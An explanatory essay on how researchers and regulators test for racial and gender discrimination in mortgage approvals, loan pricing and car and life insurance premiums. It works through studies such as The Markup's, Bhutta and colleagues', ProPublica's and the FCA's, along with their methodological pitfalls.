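*How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021), an investigation for the news site The Markup, analysed 2.4 million US mortgage applications from 2019. All the applicants wanted to buy a home to live in with a conventional mortgage, which the government does not insure. The statistical model's 17 variables included race, income, loan size, the share of the property's value that the applicant wanted to borrow, and the debt-to-income ratio, which is monthly debt payments divided by monthly income.

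With the other variables held constant, lenders were 1.8 times as likely to deny Black applicants as white ones. The figure was 1.7 for Native American, 1.5 for Asian and Pacific Islander, and 1.4 for Latino applicants. In Chicago, the figure for Black applicants was 2.5.

These figures are ratios of odds (the chance of denial divided by the chance of approval), so they look larger than the gaps in percentage points. If lenders denied 5% of white applicants, odds 1.8 times as high would mean denying 8.7% of similar Black applicants, a gap of 3.7 points.

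The model did not include credit scores. Lenders report them to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which withholds them from the public to protect applicants' privacy. For typical conventional mortgages, the median score was 35 points higher for white applicants than for Black applicants, so some of the gap could reflect credit history. The Mortgage Bankers Association objected that the analysis left out credit scores and credit histories, and that regulators do not consider the public data sufficient to assess fair lending. Martinez replied that the bureau had found higher denial rates for people of colour when it held credit scores constant. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much of the gap would remain if the model included credit scores.

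### Denial rates with credit scores

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) uses the confidential version of the data, which includes credit scores and the recommendations of automated underwriting systems such as Fannie Mae's. These systems cannot use race or neighbourhood, and lenders can overrule them.

In the 2024 working-paper version of their study, Bhutta and colleagues examined nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019 for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. Lenders denied 18% of Black applicants, whose average credit score was 685, and 8% of white applicants, whose average was 726. The automated systems recommended against lending to 14% of Black applicants and 5% of white applicants.

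The gap between Black and white denial rates was 9.1 percentage points before adjustment. It fell to 4.3 points among applicants with the same automated recommendation, and to 2.0 points after the researchers also controlled for credit score, debt, income, loan size, lender and other details. The remaining gap was 1.4 points for Asian applicants and 0.9 points for Hispanic applicants.

A slightly larger sample, which includes applications that never went through an automated system, shows what each kind of information contributes. The figures are percentage-point gaps in denial rates relative to white applicants.

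| Information held constant | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Items already in the data before 2018, such as income and loan size | 8.4 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| The above and credit score | 5.0 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| The above, loan-to-value ratio and debt-to-income ratio | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| The above and lender | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

Adding controls can widen a gap. The gap between Asian and white applicants nearly tripled when the researchers controlled for the older items, because Asian applicants had higher incomes on average and looked like better risks than white applicants on those items.

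The loans most like those in The Markup's analysis are conventional home-purchase loans small enough for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to buy. Lenders denied about 5% of these applications, and the remaining Black–white gap in denial rates was 1.5 percentage points. That is less than half the 3.7 points that The Markup's ratio would imply at a similar denial rate. The samples differ in other ways, so credit scores may not explain the whole difference between the two gaps.

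Industry groups also criticised The Markup for excluding loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which are designed for borrowers with lower credit scores and small deposits. Including them would probably not have removed the disparity, since Bhutta and colleagues found a larger remaining gap for FHA purchase loans, at 2.3 percentage points. A study by Popick for the FDIC found similar results, according to National Mortgage Professional's *New HMDA Data Shows Racial Disparities In Mortgage Lending Persist*. Controls explained about 70% of the difference in denial rates for conventional loans, leaving the rates for Black and Hispanic applicants 2 to 3 percentage points above those for white applicants.

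### What explains the last two points

The remaining gap could reflect discrimination or information that lenders see but researchers do not, such as savings. Bhutta and colleagues used the automated systems to look for such information. The systems do not use race, so if the researchers' data captured everything relevant, they should be equally likely to advise against Black and white applicants with the same recorded details. They were 1.5 percentage points more likely to advise against the Black applicants, who therefore seem to have been somewhat riskier in ways missing from the data.

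The researchers then ranked the 100 largest lenders by how often they denied white applicants with a given set of details. Unexplained denials of Black applicants averaged 3.8 percentage points at the strictest third of lenders and 0.7 at the most lenient third. This pattern would arise if strict lenders applied demanding standards to everyone and Black applicants more often fell short on something unrecorded. Strict lenders also had fewer late payments, which suggests their standards screened out risk. But a lender that denies more people at its own discretion also has more room for bias, so the pattern does not rule out discrimination.

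This explanation is weaker for Asian and Hispanic applicants, because the automated systems found almost no unrecorded difference between them and white applicants. Lenders often attributed their extra denials to incomplete applications or information they could not verify. These problems could result from worse service. In a survey of people who got mortgages, Black borrowers were nearly 10 percentage points more likely than similar white borrowers to say they had to redo paperwork because of processing delays, and Hispanic borrowers were about 3 percentage points more likely.

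Bhutta and colleagues conclude that unequal treatment by lenders plays a much smaller part than in the early 1990s, when a study of Boston by Munnell and others found an unexplained gap of about 8 percentage points. They add that the differences in risk may result from discrimination elsewhere, such as in the labour market.

### Which factors to hold constant

Adding controls can make an estimate of discrimination less accurate. In *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) write that including an irrelevant factor can hide real discrimination, although leaving out a factor that matters for the decision can make decisions look discriminatory when they are not.

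Suppose that two groups are equally likely to repay. A bank approves 90% of applicants who already have an account there and 60% of those who do not, although having an account says nothing about repayment. Half of group A and a fifth of group B have accounts, so the approval rates are

group A: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%

group B: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%

An analyst finds no gap when holding account ownership constant, but finds a gap of 9 points when holding only the risk of default constant. The bank cannot justify that gap by differences in risk.

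Jung and colleagues therefore propose estimating each applicant's risk from all the available information, then comparing decisions while holding only that estimate constant. The analyst then calculates how much the result would change if an important factor were missing from the data.

The right controls also depend on the kind of discrimination. A test for disparate treatment needs to compare applicants who looked the same to the lender, even if some of the lender's criteria were pointless. Bhutta and colleagues set out to do this. The small gap that remained after their controls is not evidence against disparate impact, and they note that standards stricter than the automated ones may be hard to justify when the government bears most of the credit risk. A credit score is also a debatable control if it is noisier for some groups.

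If a fully automated lender does not use race, a regression that holds every input to its model constant will show no racial gap in its decisions, however badly the model misjudges a group's risk.

### Interest rates

Approved borrowers can still face unequal prices. In *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) studied mortgages sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac or insured by the FHA. These arrangements take most of the default risk off lenders, so they have less reason to charge riskier borrowers more than the cost of the guarantee. Black and Latino borrowers still paid significantly higher interest rates than other borrowers of equivalent risk, which cost them an estimated total of over $450 million a year.

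The same study also found price disparities at fintech lenders, which take applications online and automate much of the process. On mortgages sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the disparities were similar to those at traditional lenders. On FHA loans, they were smaller at fintech lenders for mortgages issued from 2009 to 2015 and for refinancing in 2018 and 2019.

Estimates of the interest-rate gap vary. An earlier draft by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019), *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, put it at 7.9 basis points (0.079 percentage points) on loans to buy a home, or about $9 a month on a 30-year loan of $200,000. For 2018 and 2019, Bhutta and colleagues found unexplained gaps of only 1 basis point for Black borrowers and 2 for Hispanic borrowers, about $1 or $2 a month, plus slightly higher upfront fees. The studies cover different years and may use different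 controls. Bhutta and colleagues compared borrowers at the same lender, so their estimates would exclude any gap that arose because minority borrowers more often used expensive lenders.

The two groups also disagree about approvals. In the 2019 draft, Bartlett's team estimated that discrimination led to the rejection of 0.74 to 1.3 million minority applications between 2009 and 2015, but found no discrimination in approvals by fintech lenders. Bhutta and colleagues object that Bartlett's team did not account for credit scores when estimating denial gaps. In Bhutta and colleagues' own data, the unexplained denial gap for Black applicants was 1.9 points wider at fintech lenders than at other lenders. Their evidence on approvals is stronger because they had credit scores, though it covers later years.

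### Default rates and inframarginality

An outcome test checks for bias by comparing how often approved borrowers in each group default. The economist Gary Becker proposed it in 1957 as a way to work around missing control variables. If a lender holds Black applicants to a higher standard than white applicants, the Black applicants it approves should default less often than the white applicants it approves. The auditor needs to know only each borrower's group and whether they repaid.

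The trouble is inframarginality: Becker's reasoning concerns borderline applicants, while the data usually give an average over everyone approved. Suppose a lender can tell each applicant's chance of repaying, and 1,000 people from each group apply:

| Chance of repaying | Group A applicants | Group B applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 100 |
| 88% | 200 | 200 |
| 82% | 100 | 200 |
| 60% | 200 | 500 |

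If the lender approves everyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying, it treats the groups alike. Yet 91.6% of its group A borrowers repay, compared with 87.0% in group B, because far more of group A is well above the cut-off. An analyst using the outcome test would wrongly conclude that the lender had favoured group B.

The test can also miss real discrimination. If the lender raised the cut-off to 85% for group B only, it would reject 200 people in group B whom it would have approved if they were in group A. Repayment in group B would rise to 90.3%, still below group A's, so the test would again suggest that the lender favoured group B.

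One remedy is to study borderline applicants directly. This works when cases are assigned at random to strict or lenient officials, which is rare in lending. Another is the threshold test in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016), which uses a statistical model to estimate each group's cut-off and spread of risk. The test's results can depend heavily on the form of the model.

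### Combining approval and repayment rates

In *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2025) propose a much simpler test. It indicates discrimination against a group only if that group has a lower approval rate than the other group and its approved members repay at a higher rate. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive or indicates discrimination against the other group.

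| Cut-off for group B (group A's stays at 80%) | Group B approved | Group B repayment | Result of the combined test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 87.0% | Inconclusive |
| 85% | 30% | 90.3% | Inconclusive |
| 90% | 10% | 95.0% | Discrimination against group B |

Group A has an approval rate of 80% and a repayment rate of 91.6% in every row. The combined test does not report discrimination in the first row, where there is none, misses the moderate discrimination in the second and detects the severe discrimination in the third.

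Gaebler and Goel proved that a positive result is correct under one main assumption. Among applicants with the same chance of repaying, group B's share must either keep rising or keep falling as that chance increases. The example meets this assumption because group B's share keeps falling, from 71% of applicants with a 60% chance to 17% of those with a 95% chance.

The proof has two cases. If group B is riskier than group A, its approved members would repay at a lower rate under the same cut-off, and at a still lower rate under a more lenient one, so a higher repayment rate can only come from a stricter cut-off. If group B is safer, its approval rate would be at least as high as group A's under the same or a more lenient cut-off, so a lower approval rate can only come from a stricter cut-off. The auditor doesn't need to know which group is riskier, because the test requires both a higher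 repayment rate and a lower approval rate.

The assumption can fail when lenders can judge one group's risk much better than the other's. In an example from Gaebler and Goel's 2024 preprint, a lender applies one cut-off to everybody, approves 50% of one group and 38% of the other, and sees repayment rates of 62% and 67%. The combined test would wrongly indicate discrimination against the second group. Thin credit files can produce the same error. In the earlier example with a low cut-off, 86.8% of group A and 92.1% of group B passed, but the average true quality of those who passed was higher in group A (about 0.22 against 0.11), so the test would indicate discrimination against group A, which had the better data.

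To see how often this matters, the researchers estimated risk for applicants to an online lender, criminal defendants, people stopped by the police and law school applicants. The assumption held approximately in all four settings. In simulations based on these data, the combined test was nearly always right when it gave a conclusive result, while the ordinary outcome test often indicated discrimination against the group that the lender or official actually favoured. When base rates differed greatly, the combined test detected only severe discrimination.

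Both tests define discrimination as applying different cut-offs to different groups on the lender's best estimate of risk. Suppose people in group B default more often than people in group A with identical files, and a lender that knows this demands better files from group B. Its borderline borrowers from both groups are then equally risky, so neither test detects discrimination, even though the lender is using group membership to decide. Bhutta and colleagues raise this objection to outcome tests. They also point out that default is a poor measure of a mortgage lender's profit, since the government guarantees many loans and some borrowers repay early.

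### Comparing profits

When lenders set a separate interest rate for each borrower, an auditor can compare profits instead of default rates. Suppose a lender makes one-year loans of 1,000, recovers nothing from defaulters and wants to earn 8% on average. It must collect an average of 1,080 per loan. If the risk of default is 10%, it must ask each borrower to repay 1,200 (0.9 × 1,200 = 1,080). If the risk is 20%, it must ask for 1,350 (0.8 × 1,350 = 1,080). The two kinds of borrower default at different rates but are equally profitable, so comparing profits avoids the problem of inframarginality.

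If the lender misjudges risk, its profits will differ between groups. If it charges two groups for a 10% risk, it earns only 5.6% on the group whose true risk is 12% but 10.4% on the group whose true risk is 8%. Borrowers in the second group are paying too much.

Coots and colleagues applied this test to 79,251 three-year personal loans that a US online platform made in 2019. Software alone decided whom to approve and what to charge. The platform had estimated borrowers' race with BISG and their sex from first names. The researchers measured profit as the annual rate of return from borrowers' actual repayments.

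| Group | Defaulted | Average annual percentage rate (APR) | Lender's annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10.7% | 19.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Hispanic | 12.4% | 20.3% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 10.6% | 19.1% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Black | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| Women | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Men | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |

Black borrowers paid higher interest rates than white borrowers on average, but not by enough to offset their more frequent defaults. Women paid almost the same rates as men, although they defaulted less often. The platform therefore undercharged Black borrowers and overcharged women relative to their risk.

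### Other explanations for the profit gap

Aversion to risk is not an innocent explanation for the platform's lower profits on Black and male borrowers. A lender that dislikes risk may want a higher return from riskier borrowers, and this platform set its target returns that way, so it would have earned less from these groups if they were safer than the rest. But Coots and colleagues found that its targets for them were among the highest, and that it lost a larger share of the money it lent them. Its aversion to risk should therefore have made these loans slightly more profitable than others.

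Shopping around could also explain the gaps. If men and Black applicants were choosier, they would accept only the cheapest offers, which earn the lender least. To test this, the researchers used 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 to predict the return on each approved loan as if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer. They based the prediction on the loan's size, its interest rate and the applicant's estimated risk, and the gaps remained. This evidence is less direct, because the researchers derived the prediction formula from data on people who had accepted loans, who may differ from those who declined.

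A lender might also charge more to people who are less sensitive to price. That would count as discrimination under the test if it affected one group more than another. Coots and colleagues consider this a strength because US courts have rejected "market forces" as a justification for unequal loan terms.

### Ignoring race or pricing risk accurately

The most likely explanation is that the platform's model misjudged risk. The company withheld its risk scores but supplied all of the model's inputs, so Coots and colleagues used them to build their own model, without using race or sex. Their model was calibrated for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers and for men, but it underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers and slightly overestimated the risk of lending to women.

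The platform's interest rates support this explanation. Borrowers charged the same rate should be about equally risky, but at any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. A regulator could repeat this check without seeing the model.

Leaving out a protected attribute normally produces such errors, so they do not mean that the developers were careless. As in the earlier home insurance example, the model predicts an average over the groups, which is too low for a group whose risk is higher for reasons the inputs do not capture. One possible reason is that people in that group have less help from relatives in an emergency than others with similar incomes.

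When the researchers added estimated race and sex, the predictions matched actual default rates in every group. Overall accuracy barely changed, with the AUC rising from 0.665 to 0.667, but the consequences for some groups were larger:

| Group | Change in approval rate (percentage points) | Change in average APR (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −3 | +0.8 |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | About +1 | About 0 |
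| Women | +1.5 | About 0 |
| Men | −0.5 | +0.3 |

A US lender could not use this model, because setting prices by race or sex is disparate treatment. But the blind model's prices differ between groups in ways that risk does not explain, which could count as disparate impact. Coots and colleagues suggest that Congress wrote the lending laws with biased loan officers in mind, and banning those officers from considering race was a natural remedy. A lender could look for a permitted input that captures the missing information, but nobody knows which input would, or whether lenders could collect it.

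The choice between the blind model and the corrected model depends on the purpose of the law. If the law is meant to make everyone pay for their own risk, women have a complaint against the blind model. If it is meant to ensure that nobody pays more because of their race, the corrected model is worse, since it would charge two applicants with identical finances different prices for that reason.

### What the profit test cannot detect

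The three-year loans began in 2019, so most payments fell due during the COVID-19 pandemic. If the pandemic hurt some groups' finances more than others', even accurate forecasts could have led to unequal profits. The pandemic is less likely to be the whole explanation, because other studies found that credit scores also underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. The audit covers only one platform, and errors in estimating borrowers' race may have made the racial gap look smaller than it was.

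Profits also provide no information about people who never received a loan. Suppose a lender turned away half of its qualified Black applicants at random and charged the rest a fair price. Its returns would be the same for every group, and Coots and colleagues acknowledge that their test would not detect the discrimination. An auditor would have to compare approval rates across racial groups for applicants with similar risk.

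## Testing insurance prices and underwriting

The law lets insurers charge riskier customers more, so a higher average premium for one group does not prove discrimination. An auditor needs to know whether premiums differ between groups by more than expected claims do. Insurers rarely publish claims data by neighbourhood, so many audits combine prices from one source with claims data from another.

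### Premiums and payouts by zip code

In 2017, the news organisation ProPublica and the magazine Consumer Reports compared car insurance prices with claims in California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas, the only states that gave them payouts by zip code. ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* describes the method. The journalists obtained quotes from a commercial data firm for one kind of driver, a 30-year-old female teacher with excellent credit and no accidents who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry. They looked only at liability cover, which pays for harm to other people and their property. To measure risk, they divided the liability claims insurers paid in each zip code by the number of insured cars there.

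They then fitted one curve relating premiums to payouts in minority zip codes and another for the rest, and compared the two curves in areas with high payouts. In Illinois and Missouri, a minority zip code was one where more than half of residents were not white. In Texas, the threshold was more than 66%. California's definition also depended on income and uninsured drivers. In Illinois, 33 of 34 insurers charged over 10% more in minority zip codes than in others with similar payouts. So did 21 of 25 in Missouri, 9 of 18 in Texas and 8 of 21 in California.

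ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas* compares two Chicago zip codes, one mainly minority and one mainly white. Insurers paid out about $172 a year per car in the minority zip code and $216 in the white one. Geico Casualty quoted the same driver $409 in the minority zip code and $338 in the white one. But most insurers had much smaller price gaps within Chicago than across Illinois, and only eight had gaps above 10% in the city. State Farm's gap was 19% for Illinois and about zero for Chicago. A 1972 state law requires each insurer to charge one price for bodily injury cover throughout the city, so only the price of property damage cover can vary.

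In California, the journalists found a possible cause of the disparity. When an insurer has too few claims in a rural zip code, it can choose neighbouring zip codes to pool it with. The insurers with the widest disparities did this, and often assigned the pooled areas a lower risk than the state's figures suggested. These areas tend to be whiter, so part of the disparity may come from insurers undercharging white neighbourhoods.

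### The industry's reply

The main objection was that the study compared one driver's premium with the claims of every driver in the area. James Lynch, who was chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, a trade group, illustrated this with an invented example in *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible* (2017). In the example, a person who drives 10,000 miles a year costs an insurer $200, and a person who drives 5,000 miles costs $100. Everyone in a white zip code drives 10,000 miles, and everyone in a minority zip code drives 5,000. An insurer that would charge any 10,000-mile driver $200, wherever the driver lives, is pricing by risk, but that premium equals the average payout in the white zip code and is twice the average payout in the minority one.

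The objection is sound in principle, but the example does not show that drivers in minority zip codes have lower claims for such reasons. Lynch also objected that the study mostly ignored differences in how much coverage people buy, since lower limits mean smaller payouts for the same accidents. This could have affected the results in three states, but it is a weaker explanation in California, where the state's figures treated every policy as having the minimum coverage.

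California's insurance regulator also objected that one insurer's claims in a zip code can differ greatly from the industry average. ProPublica could test this only for Nationwide, which had disclosed its own losses in California. The gap for Nationwide's subsidiary Allied was 14% using the state's data and 21% using Nationwide's. This supports the study but does not answer the objection about comparing one driver with everyone in the area.

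### Comparing the premiums and claims of the same people

A loss ratio is the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims. It avoids the mismatch because both figures cover the same customers. Lynch (2021), in *Rating Automobile Insurance*, presented these loss ratios from an insurers' association:

| Area | Minority neighbourhoods | Other neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 55.0% | 53.8% |
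| Rest of Illinois | 57.2% | 58.5% |
| Missouri | 66.0% | 62.6% |
| Texas | 70.2% | 66.0% |

If insurers overcharged minority neighbourhoods, they would normally pay out a smaller share of premiums in claims there. The share was smaller only in Illinois outside Chicago, and the difference was small.

These averages do not rule out what ProPublica found. Suppose half the drivers in a neighbourhood each cost an insurer $100 in claims, the other half each cost $300, and the insurer charges them all the same price. The neighbourhood's loss ratio can look normal even though the safer drivers pay too much. ProPublica's comparison used a driver of the safer kind, with a clean record and excellent credit. Averages over many insurers can also hide a few that overcharge.

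Some customers can also be overcharged when loss ratios are equal, because some expenses are the same for every policy. If an insurer needs $200 per policy for expenses, fair premiums for customers with expected claims of $300 and $600 are $500 and $800, which give loss ratios of 60% and 75%. If the insurer instead set both loss ratios at 60%, it would charge the second customer $1,000, which is $200 too much.

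### The District of Columbia's review

*Evaluating Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance*, released in November 2024 by the District of Columbia's insurance department (DISB), used data on actual policies. DISB required every car insurer in the city to submit data from 2019 to 2021. It estimated customers' race from their names and addresses with BIFSG and examined policies covering one car and one driver.

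Black drivers in Washington, D.C. paid an average of $1,031 a year for car insurance and white drivers $705, a gap of $326. The gap was still $271 after the Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (DISB) accounted for age, driving record, coverage limits and several other factors. Neighbourhood was not the reason, because the District does not let insurers use it to set prices. DISB thinks credit scores and homeowner discounts may explain part of the gap, but it had not collected data on either.

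DISB could match premiums with claims for 237,595 policies from 2019 and 2020. The last column of this table shows average premiums minus average claims.

| Estimated group | Average premium | Average claims paid | Loss ratio | Premium minus claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | $710 | $256 | 36% | $453 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | $735 | $280 | 38% | $455 |
| Hispanic | $859 | $370 | 43% | $489 |
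| Black | $1,024 | $612 | 60% | $413 |

Black customers' premiums were 1.44 times those of white customers, but their claims were 2.38 times as high. After paying claims, insurers also had fewer dollars left from the average Black customer than from the average white customer, so these data give no sign that they overcharged Black drivers as a group. Hispanic customers had a higher loss ratio than white customers, but insurers had an average of $36 more left from each Hispanic customer. That would be an overcharge if insurers' expenses were mostly a fixed amount per policy, but not if they rose in proportion to the premium, as a sales commission might.

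Carrier Management (2024), a trade publication, reported that the industry quickly treated the study as confirmation that its pricing was not unfairly discriminatory. The Consumer Federation of America's *Landmark Washington Report on Unintentional Bias Finds Racial Premium Gap* (2024) responded that the findings should lead to changes in the market.

They could disagree because DISB tested whether premiums differed by race, not whether prices matched risk. It accounted for factors with a "rational explanation", meaning a plausible link to accidents that a customer could understand, such as a driving record. DISB doubts that credit scores qualify, even if they predict claims. It suggests a future "balancing test" that would let insurers use such a factor if its value in predicting claims outweighed its role as a proxy for race. It has not designed the test or decided how large a gap is acceptable.

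Claims are also an imperfect measure of how people drive. DISB points out that wealthy drivers can more easily pay for a repair themselves instead of filing a claim, and more often have secure off-street parking.

### The coefficient-shift test

An auditor can test whether a variable stands in for race by fitting a regression without race, then adding race and measuring how much the variable's coefficient changes. In the earlier home insurance example, adding group membership to a regression of claims costs on postcode reduces the postcode coefficient from 160 to 100.

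The test can fail if the auditor uses prices instead of claims costs. The insurer in that example charges everyone in a postcode the same price, so a regression of its prices on postcode gives a coefficient of 160 with or without group membership, and the test misses the proxy effect. If the regression leaves out some of the insurer's inputs, the coefficient may change when group membership is added, but the change partly reflects the missing inputs.

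Huang and Hooker applied the test to prices, using ProPublica's quotes from 34 Illinois insurers in 923 zip codes, of which 104 had mostly minority residents. The suspected proxy was the average payout in the zip code. They flagged an insurer if adding the zip code's minority status to the regression changed the coefficient on payouts by a statistically significant amount and by more than 10%.

The usual way to test the shift treats the two regressions as independent. But both use the same prices, so their estimates tend to rise and fall together, and the difference between them is much more certain than either estimate alone:

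standard error of the shift = √(first standard error² + second standard error² − 2 × covariance)

If each coefficient has a standard error of 10 and their correlation is 0.99, the standard error of the shift between them is 1.4. Ignoring the covariance would give 14.1.

In the Illinois data, the correction reduced the standard error by 92% on average. At Metropolitan Property and Casualty, the coefficient shifted by 12.5%, which is 1.3 standard errors by the usual formula and 15.7 by the corrected one. The shift was significant at none of the 34 insurers by the usual formula and at all of them by the corrected one. At 16 of them, it also exceeded 10%.

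When a test is this precise, the result depends almost entirely on the size threshold, and Huang and Hooker acknowledge that 10% is a judgement. Because the threshold is relative to the original coefficient, insurers with small price gaps can also exceed it. USAA Casualty did so with a shift of 11.5%, although its adjusted price gap between minority and white zip codes was only $35 a year. State Farm had a larger gap of $92 but stayed below the threshold with a shift of 7.4%.

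Average payouts are also an awkward proxy, because they measure the risk in an area and Huang and Hooker treat them as a legitimate factor in their other test. A flag therefore does not identify which of an insurer's own pricing variables, if any, stands in for race.

### Uncertainty when prices follow a fixed formula

The other test was conditional parity, which compares prices in minority and white zip codes with similar payouts. Huang and Hooker also controlled for whether a zip code was in Chicago.

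Auditors often judge whether a price gap could be due to chance by using standard errors that assume each price contains random noise of the same typical size. A pricing formula normally has no noise, because the same details produce the same quote every time. The variation left over after the regression comes from the part of the formula that the auditor's simpler equation misses, and it may be larger in some areas than in others. The estimated gap is still uncertain, since a different sample of zip codes would give a different result.

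Suppose an auditor has 900 white zip codes and 100 minority ones. The regression typically misses the actual price by $50 in white zip codes and $150 in minority ones. The ordinary formula pools these errors and gives a standard error of about $7 for the price gap between the groups. The correct figure is about $15, because the estimate for the smaller group is much less certain. If the two error sizes were swapped, the ordinary formula would give $15 and the correct figure would be $7.

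Huang and Hooker therefore used a robust standard error, which allows the size of the errors to vary with the inputs. For the 34 insurers, it ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the ordinary one. Using it did not change any conclusion about price gaps, because the gaps were so large.

### Equivalence testing

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is no gap, so an insurer can pass simply because the sample is small. Equivalence testing starts from the assumption that the gap is at least as large as the regulator's limit, and the insurer passes only if the data rule this out. In practice, the auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the gap, and compares it with the limit. With a limit of 5% in either direction, the two methods can give different answers:

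| Confidence interval for the gap | Ordinary significance test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 3% | Significant gap | Pass |
| −4% to 12% | No significant gap | Not enough information |
| 7% to 13% | Significant gap | Fail |

This puts the burden of proof on the insurer. It suits a regulator better than an ordinary test because the insurer controls the pricing system and holds the data. It also prevents a large insurer from failing because of a trivial gap.

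Huang and Hooker set two limits. The price gap between minority zip codes and comparable white ones had to be within 5% of the average premium, or $18.51 a year, and the ratio of the two prices had to be between 0.8 and 1.25. None of the 34 insurers met both limits. Their prices were 9% to 43% higher in minority zip codes ($34 to $158 a year). Half of the insurers met the ratio limit but not the 5% limit.

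These results do not independently confirm ProPublica's study, because they use the same quotes. Better standard errors also do not resolve Lynch's objection to comparing one driver with all drivers in an area. The payouts dated from 2012 to 2014 and the quotes from 2017, and the regression had only two controls. Random errors in the payout figures are unlikely to explain the largest gaps, since average payouts were only about 12% higher in minority zip codes, but they could explain some of the smaller ones. The data also describe neighbourhoods, so they cannot show whether an insurer charges Black and white customers in the same zip code different prices.

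### British studies with and without claims data

In 2022, the British charity Citizens Advice analysed car insurance spending by 18,000 people who had come to it for help with debt. People of colour paid an average of £250 a year more than white people, regardless of gender, age and income. The charity also commissioned 649 test quotes for six invented customers in eight postcodes. Quotes were at least £280 higher in postcodes where most residents were people of colour. Neither analysis used claims data, but a regulator later obtained the insurers' own estimates of risk.

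Citizens Advice concluded that crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density could not account for the price difference. This is a weak test with only eight postcodes, because many other things also differ between them. The charity's estimate that people of colour pay £213 million a year too much assumes the same gap exists across England. Its report, *Discriminatory pricing*, describes the research as exploratory.

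The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British insurers, published a much larger study in December 2025. *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, by Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, examined 6.1 million policies from 2019 to early 2024. The researchers did not know customers' ethnicity, so they used the ethnic make-up of the small area where each customer lived, typically home to 1,000 to 3,000 people. They had the insurer's forecast of claims for each policy, and they also controlled for age, type of policy, how long the customer had held it, and whether the area was urban.

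| Place | Residents from minority ethnic backgrounds | Average premium | Unexplained difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 |
| Bradford | 21% | £543 | £13 |
| Brixton | 35% | £635 | £22 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 |

The unexplained difference is the gap in price between each place and a hypothetical area that is entirely white but otherwise similar. In Luton, the difference was almost £300 before the adjustments, which explained about nine tenths of it. The remainder was statistically significant. It could reflect operating costs, extra charges where insurers have little data, or risks missing from insurers' forecasts. The FCA concluded that differences in risk "overwhelmingly" explained the differences in price.

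That conclusion depends on the insurers' forecasts being right. If an insurer overestimated claims in minority areas, holding its forecast constant would hide the overcharge. Barakov and colleagues therefore compared forecasts with claims paid. Forecasts exceeded payments by a similar amount in most areas, and by slightly more in the tenth of areas with the largest minority populations. As a share of the forecast, the excess was smaller in areas with more minority residents, which suggests that insurers did not exaggerate the risk there. However, 53% of the figures for claims paid were zero or missing, and the researchers could not tell which zeros were genuine, so they could not repeat the main analysis with actual claims.

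The study is much better evidence than the charity's about whether area prices follow risk. It does not explain why risk is higher in some areas, and Barakov and colleagues do not claim to have identified causes.

### Colorado's draft test for life insurers

A regulator can also tell insurers how to test themselves. Colorado passed a law in 2021 against unfair discrimination through insurers' use of consumer data and algorithms. In 2023, its regulator drafted a detailed test for life insurance, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*. It would apply to insurers that use external data such as credit scores, shopping habits, education or home ownership, or models built on such data. The test has these steps:

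1. The insurer uses BIFSG to estimate whether each applicant is Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, or white.
2. It fits a regression that predicts approval from estimated race. It may control for only five other factors: type of policy, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use.
3. If a group's approval rate differs from that of white applicants, the difference is significant at the 5% level and it is at least 5 percentage points, the insurer must test its variables.
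4. It fits a similar regression to the price per $1,000 of cover. A significant difference of at least 5% of the average price also means that it must test its variables.
5. To test the variables, it fits a regression with all of its inputs, adds estimated race, and compares the coefficients. If the coefficient on any external variable changes, the regulator deems that variable, and any model that uses it, unfairly discriminatory. The insurer must then fix the problem.

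The initial comparisons work reasonably well as a screen. They leave out health, which affects both approval and price in life insurance, so a gap needs explaining but does not establish discrimination. The screen can also miss large gaps at small insurers. If an insurer approved 900 of 1,000 white applicants and 24 of 30 Black applicants, the 10-point gap would not be statistically significant, and the insurer would not have to investigate further.

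The rule that any change in a coefficient is unfair is much harder to defend. Coefficients nearly always change slightly when an analyst adds a variable, if only because of chance correlations or errors in the estimates of race. The draft sets no minimum size or level of significance, so a change from 0.500 to 0.499 would count as unfair. The change doesn't have to be related to the group's disadvantage either. The rule also applies only to external data, so an insurer could have to remove a credit variable whose coefficient barely moved, even if medical history caused the whole gap.

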